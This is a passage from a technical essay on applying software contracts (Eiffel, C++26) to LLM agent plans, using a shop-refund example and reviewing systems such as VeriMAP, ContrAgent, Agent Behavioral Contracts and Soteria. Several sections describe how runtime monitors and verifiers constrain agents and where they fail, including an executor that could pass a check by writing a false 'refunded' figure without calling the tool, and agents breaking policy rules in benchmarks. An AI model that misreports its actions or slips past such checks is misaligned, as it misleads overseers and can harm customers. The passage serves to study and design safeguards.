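All these extra clauses take work, so it is reasonable to ask what they achieve. The best evidence comes from EiffelBase, the standard Eiffel library of lists, tables, trees and similar structures. Programmers had used it for years, and its routines already had contracts, but many were weak. In the class for lists, Polikarpova and colleagues found that 42 of 64 public features had incomplete postconditions, including 20 that had none. (A complete postcondition allows only one outcome for each starting state.)

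They strengthened the contracts by giving each class a mathematical description of its contents. For a list, this is the sequence of its elements, which a function computes from the stored data. A postcondition can then describe the entire list after an operation instead of only its length. In 2010, they ran AutoTest on the library with these contracts for 30 minutes. AutoTest creates objects and calls their routines at random, skips calls that would violate a precondition, and reports a fault when a routine breaks its postcondition. It found three faults that the original contracts could not have revealed.

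One was in `merge_right`, which inserts another list into the current one just after a cursor, a marker for the current position. The original postcondition had two clauses:

```
count = old count + old other.count
index = old index
```

A weak postcondition for inserting one list into another requires the number of elements to grow by the length of the inserted list and the cursor to stay where it was. Suppose the list holds f-o-l-d, the cursor is before the first letter, and the program inserts u-n. The result should be u-n-f-o-l-d, but Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) report in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* that the routine produced f-u-n-o-l-d. That list also has six letters and the cursor hasn't moved, so the weak postcondition holds. The stronger postcondition requires the new sequence to consist of the old elements up to the cursor, then the inserted list, then the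 remaining old elements, which only u-n-f-o-l-d satisfies.

The 2010 paper gives a different account of the damage, in which the routine failed to connect the end of the inserted list to the old first element, so the program could no longer reach any of the old elements. The count was still right because the routine updated it separately instead of counting the elements in the list. The refund has a similar weakness if `refunded` is a figure the tool writes into the shop's database, because it can be 70 when no money has reached the customer.

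In the much larger 2012 study, Polikarpova and colleagues took 21 classes and made a second version, EiffelBase+, with the same code but stronger postconditions and invariants. They kept the preconditions the same except in 12 routines for trees, since changing a precondition changes which calls count as valid tests. They also added 278 `modify` clauses, which list what each routine may change. AutoTest then ran 30 sessions of 80 minutes on each class in each version, for 1,680 hours in total.

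The tests found 48 real faults with the original contracts and 103 with the strong ones. Sixty-two faults appeared only with the strong contracts. Seven appeared only with the original ones, mostly because the changed preconditions excluded the calls that had exposed them. The developers of EiffelBase confirmed 107 of the 110 faults as bugs to fix. Eleven of the faults were exposed by checks that programmers would hardly ever write by hand, which a tool had generated from annotations such as the `modify` clauses.

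The strong contracts also made it easier to find where an error had started. With the original contracts, a test failed in the routine that removes an element from a set, because the element was still there afterwards. The fault was in an earlier call to `replace`, which had put the same element into the set twice. A set should not allow this, but it violated no clause in the original contracts. With the stronger invariant, the test failed in `replace` instead. This matters for plans because an executor that discovers a wrong total only at the email step may repeat or repair the wrong action.

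Writing the contracts took about one person-month, plus a week of preliminary tests to correct them. Polikarpova and colleagues estimated that this effort exposed about four defects per person-day. The contracts grew from 0.20 to 0.46 times the size of the code, and checking them didn't slow the tests significantly, perhaps because random tests mostly create small structures. The team had invented the method it was testing, which may have helped. But a bachelor's student who learned the method in eight hours and spent another 50 applying it to a C# library wrote contracts that the team judged to be of similar quality. These contracts exposed nine faults.

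It is less clear how much of this would carry over to plans. A list sits in the program's own memory, so a postcondition can compare all its elements with a saved copy. A complete description of a refund's effects would have to include the provider's ledger and the customer's bank account, and the shop can't read the bank account at all. AutoTest could also run tens of millions of tests because a broken list does no harm, while a shop can't test its refund tool that way with real money. Polikarpova and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of software might be harder, and in 2010 they singled out programs that interact with a complex environment. The result is good evidence that strong clauses expose errors that weak ones miss when a program can evaluate them, but much weaker evidence that they would double the number of errors detected in plans.

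### Letting the planner write the checks

A plan for a single complaint may run only once, so nobody will spend a month writing its contracts. The planner would have to write the promises along with the steps. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system whose planner does this. It divides a task into subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and attaches checks that the output must pass. A smaller model then carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task.

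Some of the checks are Python assertions, and others are instructions in ordinary language for a model that acts as judge. In VeriMAP's format, two checks for the refund plan might look like this:

```
{"name": "test_refund_total",
 "type": "python",
 "code": "assert outputs['refunded'] == inputs['refunded'] + 40"}

{"name": "test_email_amount",
 "type": "llm",
 "content": "Ensure the email says that the shop refunded €40."}
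```

The figure in `inputs` comes from an earlier subtask and serves as the old value. The planner's instructions call for one assertion per piece of code and for Python checks that cover the form of the output, its correctness and unusual cases such as empty lists. They don't call for frame conditions.

A subtask passes only if all its checks pass. If one fails, the executor receives the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, up to three attempts in total. If the third attempt fails, the planner writes a new plan and execution restarts from the beginning, with a limit of five rounds.

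Other systems leave the whole decision to a model. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), a language model looks at the agent's recent actions and decides whether they achieved the current subgoal. Xu and colleagues tested a similar system, in which a model judged each result against the subtask's instructions, with no checks from the planner. The table compares this system with VeriMAP and a single agent. GPT-4.1 ran the single agent and was the planner in both multi-agent systems, where the smaller GPT-4o-mini carried out and judged the subtasks.

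| Task set | Single agent, correct | Generic judge, correct | VeriMAP, correct | VeriMAP passed a wrong result | VeriMAP rejected a right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
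| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% |

VeriMAP had the highest accuracy on all five sets, but some of the leads are small. BigCodeBench-Hard had only 74 test tasks, so four percentage points are about three tasks. The order also changed with other planners. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the MultiHopRAG questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the generic judge setup and 84.4% for that model working alone.

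One of the Olympiad problems asks for a value of *x* that never solves the equation (1 + *a*)*x*⁴ + *x*³ − (3*a* + 2)*x*² − 4*a* = 0, whatever *a* is. The executor rearranged the equation into a fraction for *a* and answered 2 and −2, because the denominator is zero at both values. But the numerator is also zero at −2, and putting −2 into the original equation gives 0 = 0 for every *a*. At 2, the left side is always 16, so 2 is the only correct answer. The generic judge accepted both values. VeriMAP's planner had passed the original equation to the later step and attached a Python check on the unknowns left in the expression. The check failed, and the executor corrected its answer.

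However, the checks missed most of VeriMAP's wrong answers on Olympiad problems. If the percentages in the table are shares of all tasks, as they appear to be, more than nine in ten wrong answers passed. The planner had written plenty of checks, about 11 in Python and five in ordinary language per problem. A likely explanation is that checking the form of an answer is easy, while writing a check that recognises the right answer may require the planner to understand the problem well enough to solve it. A refund is easier to check because anybody who knows the old total can calculate the new one.

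On the programming tasks, the checks often made the opposite mistake and rejected correct work. For VeriMAP, this usually meant another attempt costing fractions of a cent. Its accuracy depended heavily on these retries. Without replanning, accuracy fell from 40.5% to 31.1% on BigCodeBench-Hard and from 41.2% to 32.0% on Olympiads, below the single agent on both. But an executor that repeated a correct refund because of a faulty check would pay the customer twice.

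VeriMAP's Python checks read the output that the executor supplies. This is enough for a mathematics problem, where the output is the answer the user wants, but not for a refund. `outputs['refunded']` is only the executor's report, so an executor that wrote 70 there without calling the tool would pass. The ordinary-language checks are stricter because the judge has the same tools as the executor and is told to confirm every claim independently, although it is also the same model. The Python assertion for the refund could stay as it is if separate code read both totals from the order's record and the executor could not fill them in.

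## Deciding when a clause is checked and what happens when it fails

The refund plan now has preconditions, postconditions and an invariant, but the shop still has to decide when the executor should test them and what the executor should do if one is false. The executor could test a clause on every run, on some runs or never. After a failed test, it could stop, log the failure and carry on, retry the step, or repair the damage.

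The contracts feature in C++26, the 2026 version of C++, covers whether to test a clause and whether to stop or log when it fails. Retrying and repairing need a further rule, which Eiffel has had for decades.

### Four settings in C++26

*Contracts for C++* (Berne, Doumler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design. According to wrocpp (2026), a guide for C++ developers, contracts are part of C++26, the standard that the C++ committee approved in Croydon in March 2026. The release announcement for the GCC compiler, reproduced in *gcc 16.1* (2026), lists contracts as implemented. Microsoft's compiler doesn't have the feature yet, and wrocpp's *contracts 2026* lists only an experimental version for Clang, another major compiler. In May, paulxicao (2026) reported in *First Experiments with C++26 Contracts (and a GCC Crash)* that a first attempt to use contracts had crashed GCC.

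In C++26, the routine that records a refund could look like this:

```
void refund(Order& order, const int amount)
    pre  (amount > 0)
    pre  (amount <= order.paid - order.refunded)
    post (order.refunded <= order.paid)
{
    const int before = order.refunded;
    order.refunded += amount;
    contract_assert (order.refunded == before + amount);
}
```

The computer tests the `pre` clauses before the body runs, the `post` clause when the routine returns normally, and the `contract_assert` clause when it reaches that line. The programmer has to save the earlier total by hand because C++26 has no equivalent of Eiffel's `old`. Berne and colleagues left that feature for a later version.

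Each test of a clause runs under one of four settings. Suppose a garbled call asks for €400 when only €90 of the customer's payment is left:

| Setting | What happens to the false precondition | Recorded total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nobody tests it | €430 |
| Observe | The program reports it and carries on | €430 |
| Enforce | The program reports it and stops | €30 |
| Quick-enforce | The program stops at once, without a report | €30 |

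The reports go to a function called the violation handler. It receives the clause's text, kind and location in the program, along with the setting in force. The recommended default handler prints this information, and developers can usually substitute their own, for example to alert a colleague.

Observe is useful for trying out a new clause, since a clause that is too strong then only produces a log entry instead of halting the work. wrocpp describes a path from observing violations in a test environment to enforcing the contracts in live use. A shop could start by observing the €90 limit on a copy of its records, because observing it on real orders would log the excessive refund but still pay it.

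Enforce also needs adjusting for plans, because in C++ it stops the entire program. If the executor shuts down between the refund and the email, the customer receives €40 without an explanation, and the unfinished plan may go unnoticed. Under enforce, the executor should instead start no further steps and hand the order to someone who can deal with it.

### Checks that change something

Meyer required that the functions in a clause not change the program's state. The rules of C++26 make such changes risky. In an example from Berne and colleagues, a clause adds 1 to a counter each time it is evaluated, and after a single call the counter might be 0, 1 or 17.

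Suppose evaluating a clause adds 1 to a counter as a side effect. The counter stays at 0 if the setting is ignore, or if the compiler can prove the result and substitutes an expression without the side effect. It can also rise above 1, because the rules allow repeated evaluation. A compiler may check two preconditions at the call and again inside the routine, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2. Berne and colleagues recommend one evaluation by default, but programmers can't rely on it.

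A safe check of whether the customer's account is open would only read the account's status. Suppose the shop sent the account one cent instead. The customer would receive the cent only if the check was switched on, and might receive two if the executor repeated the check after a network error. Even one cent could make the premise `refunded = 30` false, because the total would be €30.01 if the shop counted the payment as a refund.

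Evaluating a clause may also produce no answer. C++26 treats an exception raised while evaluating a clause as a violation, although Berne and colleagues acknowledge that the exception shows only that the clause could not be verified. StateMirror, the checker for coding agents, lets an inconclusive condition pass. The C++ rule is safer for a clause checked before a refund, because waiting does little harm. But if the provider's records are offline when a clause is checked after the refund, the rule would report a violation, which could lead the executor to pay again. A plan therefore needs a separate verdict of "unknown".

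### Whether a build may switch checks off

A developer can choose the setting with a compiler option, without editing the program. Critics object that switching contracts off for speed may also remove the checks between mutually untrusted components. The standard permits a different setting for each clause but provides no portable way to specify this in the program.

Berne and colleagues answer that contract checks are redundant by design. A correct program never violates a clause, so removing the checks doesn't change its results. Any test a program needs in order to work, as with input validation or error handling, belongs in ordinary code that no setting can remove. They recommend the enforce setting by default, so that beginners learn of their mistakes, but consider it reasonable for a fast release version to ignore contracts at run time.

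This answer is convincing when every violation is a bug, because a programmer can find the bug in testing, fix it and then run the program without the check. In the refund plan, however, a precondition can become false without anyone making a mistake, as happened with the employee's extra €60 refund. By Berne and colleagues' own rule, testing that precondition is closer to input validation than to a contract check, so the shop should put the test in a gate that is always on.

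### Retrying and repairing

Meyer's rule for Eiffel goes further than the C++ settings and covers how a routine responds to a failure. A routine must either fulfil its contract or report that it failed. When something goes wrong, a `rescue` section in the routine can take over. If there is another way to fulfil the contract, the section restores the invariant and the precondition, then runs the body again with `retry`. Otherwise, it restores the invariant and the routine reports failure to its caller, which then has the same two options.

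Before it retries, a `rescue` section has to restore any state that the failed attempt changed. Suppose `refund` raises the total from €30 to €70 and then crashes while writing to a log. If the `rescue` section retries immediately, the total rises to €110. The precondition allows the second attempt because the shop still holds €50 at that point, so again only the postcondition catches the double refund. Setting the total back to €30 before retrying avoids this.

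Inside a program, that repair is one assignment, but no assignment can bring back €40 that a payment provider has already sent to a customer. The shop can ask the customer to return the money or deduct it from a later refund, but these are new actions with their own preconditions, and they may fail.

A false precondition and a false postcondition call for different responses. When a precondition of step 2 is false, no money has moved. The executor can block the call, read the order again and ask for a new amount, which usually only causes a delay. When a postcondition is false, the step has already run, and the executor has to find out what happened before it does anything else. A total of €30 could mean that the refund never happened, and a retry might be right. If the total is €75, the customer has €5 too much. If it is €110, she has probably received the refund twice. An automatic retry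 would make the last two cases worse. But the executor can still block the next step when a postcondition is false, so that it doesn't email the customer about a refund she hasn't received.

### Clauses that an agent may break briefly

A language model may well write a rude sentence in the email occasionally, but that is less serious than a double payment. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore divides clauses into hard ones, such as a spending limit, and soft ones, such as a professional tone. A single violation of a hard clause breaches the contract, but an agent may violate a soft clause if it recovers within *k* steps. The contract also lists preconditions for the start of the session and corrective actions for soft clauses. It has no separate place for postconditions, so the shop would have to rewrite `refunded = 70` as a condition on every state after step 2.

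Since the same agent can behave differently on each run, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. An agent (*p*, δ, *k*)-satisfies a contract over a session of a given length if two things are true whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

- With probability at least *p*, every hard clause holds at every step.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft clauses that hold drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within *k* steps.

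Bhardwaj gives *p* = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and *k* = 3 as values a company might choose. The agent could then break a hard clause in about ten of 1,000 sessions. With ten soft clauses, one could be false at any time. If two were false, 80% would be true, and the agent would have three steps to repair at least one.

Because δ applies to the share of clauses, the definition allows the same soft clause to stay false for the whole session without counting as a lapse. It also leaves no time for recovery from a lapse at the last step. And the refund plan has only three steps, so *k* = 3 sets hardly any limit.

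Bhardwaj's argument for recovery rests on a short calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the agent complies at one step, *r* the probability that recovery works after a violation, and *T* the number of steps. Without recovery, the probability of complying throughout is *q*ᵀ. With *q* = 0.99 and *T* = 100, that is about 0.366. With recovery, the probability that no violation goes unrepaired is at least

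1 − *T*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

If *r* = 0.95, this is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. The improvement is large, but the calculation assumes violations and recoveries are independent, and an agent that has misunderstood the refund policy will probably repeat its mistake. The result also depends heavily on *r*. In Bhardwaj's 12-turn tests, recovery always succeeded for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. With *r* = 0.17 and the same independence assumption, the probability falls to about 0.43.

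The only evidence that contracts improve behaviour comes from Bhardwaj's own tests. Seven models gave financial advice in 420 sessions of six turns. In half the sessions, the model saw the contract's rules in its instructions and the software monitored it, while in the other half it saw no rules. GPT-4o-mini judged both halves against the same 12 clauses. It found between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract, depending on the model, and between 0 and 0.3 without one.

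Bhardwaj interprets this as greater transparency and compares the contract to a test suite, which reveals bugs without causing them. That explanation doesn't fit the set-up well, because the same evaluator also examined the sessions without a contract and found almost nothing, so the violations were not simply hidden there. The results don't show whether the rules in the instructions made the models behave worse or the evaluation worked differently in the two conditions.

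Models met 97.3% of hard clauses on average with a contract and 96.1% without, a modest gain. In these tests, the software logged hard violations but took no other action. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.93 hard violations per session with a contract, so it can't have met a target of *p* = 0.99 in those sessions. Bhardwaj also reports perfect detection on a benchmark of 200 scenarios, but concedes that it tests only whether the software correctly compares clauses with values already filled in. For example, a field may read `pii_detected: true`, and the software only has to notice that the clause requires it to be false.

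Recovery in these tests meant asking the model for a new answer before the old one counted. This would work for a draft of the email to the customer, but not for a refund, which takes effect as soon as the provider accepts it. Outside the tests, Bhardwaj's software only reports a soft violation by default, and the company using it has to supply the corrective action.

### Promises that are still open

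Some clauses concern the order of several steps, such as "after each refund, the customer gets an email". Immediately after step 2, no email has gone out, but the executor hasn't broken the promise. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a system that checks such promises against the sequence of tool calls. They would write this one as

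G(refund → F email),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

ContrAgent gives each contract one of three verdicts. FAIL means the agent has permanently violated the contract. IDLE means an assumption about the agent's surroundings has permanently failed, for instance because a policy service didn't supply valid authorisation, so the contract no longer applies. Every other case is ACTIVE. The email contract is ACTIVE after the refund, while the duty to send the email is pending, and stays ACTIVE after the email because another refund could follow. Just before the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duty. If the agent still doesn't send the email, the verdict becomes FAIL.

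A promise without a deadline can't block anything along the way, since the agent could always keep it later. The stricter form G(refund → X email) requires the email to be the agent's next action, and ContrAgent rejects any other call. In the refund plan, if "refund" meant only that the executor had called the tool, the executor would have to send an email claiming the refund had worked even when it had failed. The trigger should therefore be a refund that the shop has confirmed.

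Conditions on a proposed call are easier to enforce. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a contract requires approval before a refund and limits it to $42. If the agent tries to refund $50 after approval, the contract fails before the tool runs. Depending on the contract, ContrAgent then blocks the call, redirects it to a safer one or passes it to a person. The agent receives an explanation, for example that it must check the policy first. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, this doesn't undo what the tool has done.

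They tested the blocking on 40 tasks in each of seven areas of customer service, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked:

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
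| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the rules were only in the instructions, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. However, when Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts on recordings of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models, the contracts caught only 75.1% of the runs. They caught 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the live result. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules that their contracts didn't cover. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so an independent test would be valuable.

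Another of their experiments shows why a plan should also rank its clauses by seriousness. In recorded customer-service conversations, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the area. But it completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a rule. The main reason was a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which 97% to 99% of its otherwise successful conversations broke. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed cleanly in all four attempts was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three areas. Stopping every conversation that broke this rule would leave a shop with almost no working agent, but only logging violations of every rule would let excessive refunds through.

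### Settings for order 1182

For the refund plan, the shop can borrow the C++ names. "Enforce" would mean that the executor stops until someone or something has dealt with the failure, which suits clauses about money and about whether the email is true. "Observe" suits clauses whose failure is likely to have an innocent explanation or does little harm. "Ignore" is reasonable only for a clause about a tool whose code is fixed and well tested, because that code doesn't vary from run to run as the executor does.

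| Clause | When to test it | Setting | Response if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the order changes nothing | While testing the tool | Ignore in live use | Correct the tool |
| Order 1182 exists and belongs to this customer | Before step 2 | Enforce | Block the refund and look up the order again |
| `refunded = 30` | Immediately before step 2 | Enforce | Block the refund and recalculate the amount |
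| `0 < 40 <= paid - refunded` | Immediately before step 2 | Enforce | Block the refund and ask the planner for a new amount |
| The customer's account is open | Before step 2 | Enforce | Block the refund and offer store credit |
| `refunded = old refunded + 40` and `refunded = 70` | After step 2 | Enforce | Hold the email, don't repeat the refund, and ask an employee to investigate |
| The customer's other orders are unchanged | After step 2 | Observe | Log the difference and find out who made the change |
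| `0 <= refunded <= paid` | Before and after every step | Enforce | Stop all refunds on the order and alert an employee |
| The email gives the correct amount | Before step 3 | Enforce | Block the email and correct the draft |
| The email is polite | Before step 3 | Observe | Ask for one new draft, then send it |
| An email follows the confirmed refund | From step 2 to the end of the session | Enforce at the end | Remind the executor, then pass the task to an employee |

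## Checking the whole plan before any step runs

Suppose the customer has also returned a second item from order 1182, for which the shop owes her €60. The planner adds a step:

1. `read_order(order: 1182)`
2. `refund(order: 1182, amount: 40)`
3. `refund(order: 1182, amount: 60)`
4. `send_email(order: 1182, text: "We have refunded €100.")`

The shop can't make both payments, because it holds only €90 of her money. If the executor tests each precondition only when it reaches the step, it refunds the €40 and then blocks step 3, because only €50 is left. The shop has kept to its limit, but the customer has received only part of what she expected, and someone has to fix a half-finished plan. A check of the whole plan would have found the problem before any money moved.

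### Joining promises to premises

A plan holds together if the promise of each step implies the premise of the next. This follows from Hoare's rules of composition and consequence, and the promise may be stronger than the premise. For the two refunds, the calculation is short:

```
before step 2     paid = 120, refunded = 30
step 2 needs      40 <= 120 - 30 = 90       true
step 2 promises   refunded = 70, paid unchanged
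step 3 needs      60 <= 120 - 70 = 50       false
```

If a checker tested both refunds against the current record, both would pass, since €40 and €60 are each less than €90. The conflict appears only when the checker starts step 3 from the state that step 2's postcondition specifies. Reversing the order doesn't help, because a refund of €60 would leave €30, which is too little for the refund of €40.

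The calculation works only if the promises are strong enough. Without the frame condition that `paid` stays the same, the checker couldn't use the figure of 120 in step 3. If step 2 promised only a confirmation number, the checker would have no new total to subtract.

The planner may also write the plan before step 1 has returned any figures. The checker can then work backwards from step 3, which needs at least €60 of the payment to be left. Step 2 removes €40, so at least €100 must be left before step 2. The planner can add a branch after step 1 that makes both refunds if at least €100 is left and otherwise asks an employee.

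A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), compares checks before, during and after execution. A check in advance can reject a plan before anything irreversible happens, but it needs the complete plan. A runtime check also works for an agent that chooses each action after seeing the last result, but it can't cover actions the agent hasn't generated yet. A runtime monitor also checks only the run it observes, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out, whereas a check of the plan can cover branches that a particular customer never triggers.

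### Plans that a prover can read

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Princeton University and the software company Snowflake. A language model writes a plan, and an automated prover checks the whole plan before the executor calls any tool.

Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a flowchart in which each box is a state (a stage of the procedure) and each arrow is a transition that can make at most one tool call. An arrow may carry a guard, a true-or-false condition on the data collected so far, and the executor can follow the arrow only if its guard is true. The plan ends in an accepting state if it completed the task, or in a halting state if it couldn't safely continue.

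The two refunds might look like this in Soteria's planning language, leaving out the email:

```
def Refund_Two_Items(id: str):

    @state
    def LOOKUP():
        order = call(Read-Order, id)
        goto(CHECK)

    @state
    def CHECK():
        if order.paid - order.refunded >= 40:
            goto(FIRST)
        goto(ASK_EMPLOYEE)

    @state
    def FIRST():
        after_first = call(Refund, order, 40)
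        goto(SECOND)

    @state
    def SECOND():
        after_second = call(Refund, after_first, 60)
        goto(DONE)

    accepting(DONE)
    halting(ASK_EMPLOYEE)
```

In Soteria, a tool's precondition can refer only to its inputs, and its postcondition only to its inputs and outputs. The refund tool in this example therefore takes the whole order record and returns an updated one. Its precondition is that the refund amount is above zero and no more than `order.paid - order.refunded`. Its postcondition is that, in the returned record, `refunded` has increased by that amount and `paid` is unchanged.

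The guard in `CHECK` contains a mistake, because it makes sure that the shop can afford only the first refund. To find such mistakes, the verifier carries a symbolic state through the plan. This is a formula, written Σ(*s*), that describes every combination of values the plan's variables could have on reaching state *s*. On each arrow, the verifier adds the guard and the postcondition of the tool call. If several arrows lead to the same state, it joins their formulas with "or". Here the formula grows like this:

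| State | What the verifier adds |
|---|---|
| `CHECK` | `0 <= order.refunded <= order.paid`, promised by the lookup |
| `FIRST` | `order.paid - order.refunded >= 40`, from the guard |
| `SECOND` | `after_first.refunded = order.refunded + 40` and `after_first.paid = order.paid`, promised by the first refund |

### Three checks

The first check covers tool contracts. For a call to tool *a* with arguments *v* under guard *g*, the verifier must prove

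Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*ₐ(*v*),

which means that the facts collected so far, together with the guard, imply the tool's precondition. At `SECOND`, the precondition is that at least €60 is left after the first refund, so the order must have had at least €100 left at the start. The formula guarantees only €40, so the proof fails and Soteria rejects the plan. If the planner changes the guard to `>= 100`, the proof succeeds. Order 1182 has €90 left, so the executor would then go to `ASK_EMPLOYEE` without paying anything.

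The next check, which He and colleagues call progress, looks for places where the plan could get stuck. If the planner had written one branch for orders with at least €100 left and another for orders with nothing left, order 1182 would fit neither. The check also rejects states that no run can reach. For example, it would reject a branch for orders where the shop has refunded more than the customer paid, because the lookup's postcondition rules out such orders. But a plan could pass all three checks without achieving what the customer wants, for instance by sending every request to an employee.

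The remaining check covers the shop's or airline's policies, which often concern several calls. He and colleagues use the example of an airline that cancels a reservation only if the passenger hasn't flown any of its flights. The rule is

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: No-Flown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true.

Before a plan cancels a reservation, it must call the tool `No-Flown` on that reservation and get "true". To prove this, the verifier keeps a numbered log of calls that exists only in the proof. The rule must hold at every end state for any log the plan could have produced. In He and colleagues' example, a planner omits the `No-Flown` call. The log contains a cancellation but no such call, so the proof fails, and Soteria reports to the planner which rule the plan violates.

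The verifier also records which tool results contributed to each variable, so a rule can require that the refund amount come from the reservation. This rule would catch an amount the model made up. It wouldn't catch a wrong calculation, such as a refund of twice the ticket price, because that amount is also derived from the reservation.

Soteria uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for its proofs. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that Dafny translates a program and its contracts into an intermediate language called Boogie, and that the theorem prover Z3 then tries to prove that the conditions hold. Soteria allows 10 seconds per state, and a prover can fail to finish even when the plan is correct.

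After a failed check, the planner gets an error message and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the one with the strongest partial proof and warns the executor about the rules it couldn't prove. Soteria also rejects any plan that contains a loop, so a planner can't write "repeat the refund until it works", which is probably an advantage when the plan involves payments.

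### Plans made of smaller plans

Long plans are hard to write correctly, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a reservation, and verifies each one separately against its own contract. When a larger plan uses a sub-plan, the verifier proves that the sub-plan's precondition holds and then assumes its postcondition, without examining its steps. Hoare had pointed out the same advantage for programs, where a programmer can always replace one subroutine with another that meets the same specification.

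He and colleagues tested the effect of sub-plans on airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation. It produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. With sub-plans, the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8, and the share of plans that passed at the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%.

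### When the plan runs

A proof about the plan doesn't force the executor to follow it. Soteria shows the executor the remaining steps and removes branches as results rule them out, but the executor may still call any tool. A monitor therefore checks each proposed call. It tests the tool's precondition on the actual arguments, adds the call to the list of earlier calls, and evaluates the policy rules on the extended list. If the precondition or any rule is false, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason. The executor can then look for another route in the plan.

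After the call, the monitor tests whether the tool's postcondition holds for the result and aborts the run if it doesn't. He et al. reason that the verifier relied on the postcondition when it approved the plan, so if the postcondition is false, the proof no longer supports the remaining steps.

Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor can't detect a violation from the write alone, so it checks these rules when the task ends.

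Soteria also has a strict mode, available only for fully verified plans, that allows only the calls in the plan. Suppose a customer asks the airline to cancel one reservation and look up another. In the normal mode, the executor can do the lookup at any point because it breaks no rule. In the strict mode, Soteria blocks the lookup unless the plan includes it. That would be annoying in a conversation, but it may be worth it for a plan that pays out money.

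### Test results

He and colleagues ran Soteria on 207 tasks. Fifty came from τ²-Airline and 114 from τ²-Retail, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer under a written policy. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks with many tool calls, and involved files, documents and terminal commands. A language model drafted the contracts and policy rules, and the researchers checked and completed them by hand, which took a few hours per task set. They ended up with 24 rules for Airline, 33 for Retail and 41 for Toolathlon.

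They compared Soteria with four baselines that used the same models, tools and written policies. The first had no safeguards. The second, NeMo Guardrails, uses a language model to judge each proposed call against the policy. The third, AgentSpec, from *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), blocks calls that violate rules, and He and colleagues translated their own rules into its format. The fourth, Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, monitors hard and soft clauses.

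Their main measure, success, counts a task only if the agent completed it without violating a rule. The last column of the table shows how many tasks the best baseline completed when violations don't count against it:

| Tasks | Model | Soteria, success | Best baseline, success | Best baseline, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
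| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 58.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| τ²-Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 35.1% | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 45.6% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1% | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.7% | 20.9% |
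| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.6% | 11.6% | 30.2% |

Soteria had the highest success rate in all 12 comparisons and 100% conformance, meaning no violations. The baselines' conformance was at most 93%. On Airline tasks, Soteria cost about 2.5 times as much per task as Opus without safeguards, mainly because it makes a new plan at every turn. On Toolathlon, where it needs only one plan per task, it cost less than half as much.

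### What the conformance score measures

He and colleagues scored conformance with the same rules that Soteria's monitor enforces. Of the 98 rules they list, 96 concern only the proposed call and the calls before it. The monitor blocks any call that would break one of these, so as long as it works correctly, the count of violations must be zero. A count of zero therefore shows that the monitor works, but it isn't independent evidence that the agents behaved well. The other two rules require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. Blocking a call can't enforce those, so the absence of violations is more informative for these two rules.

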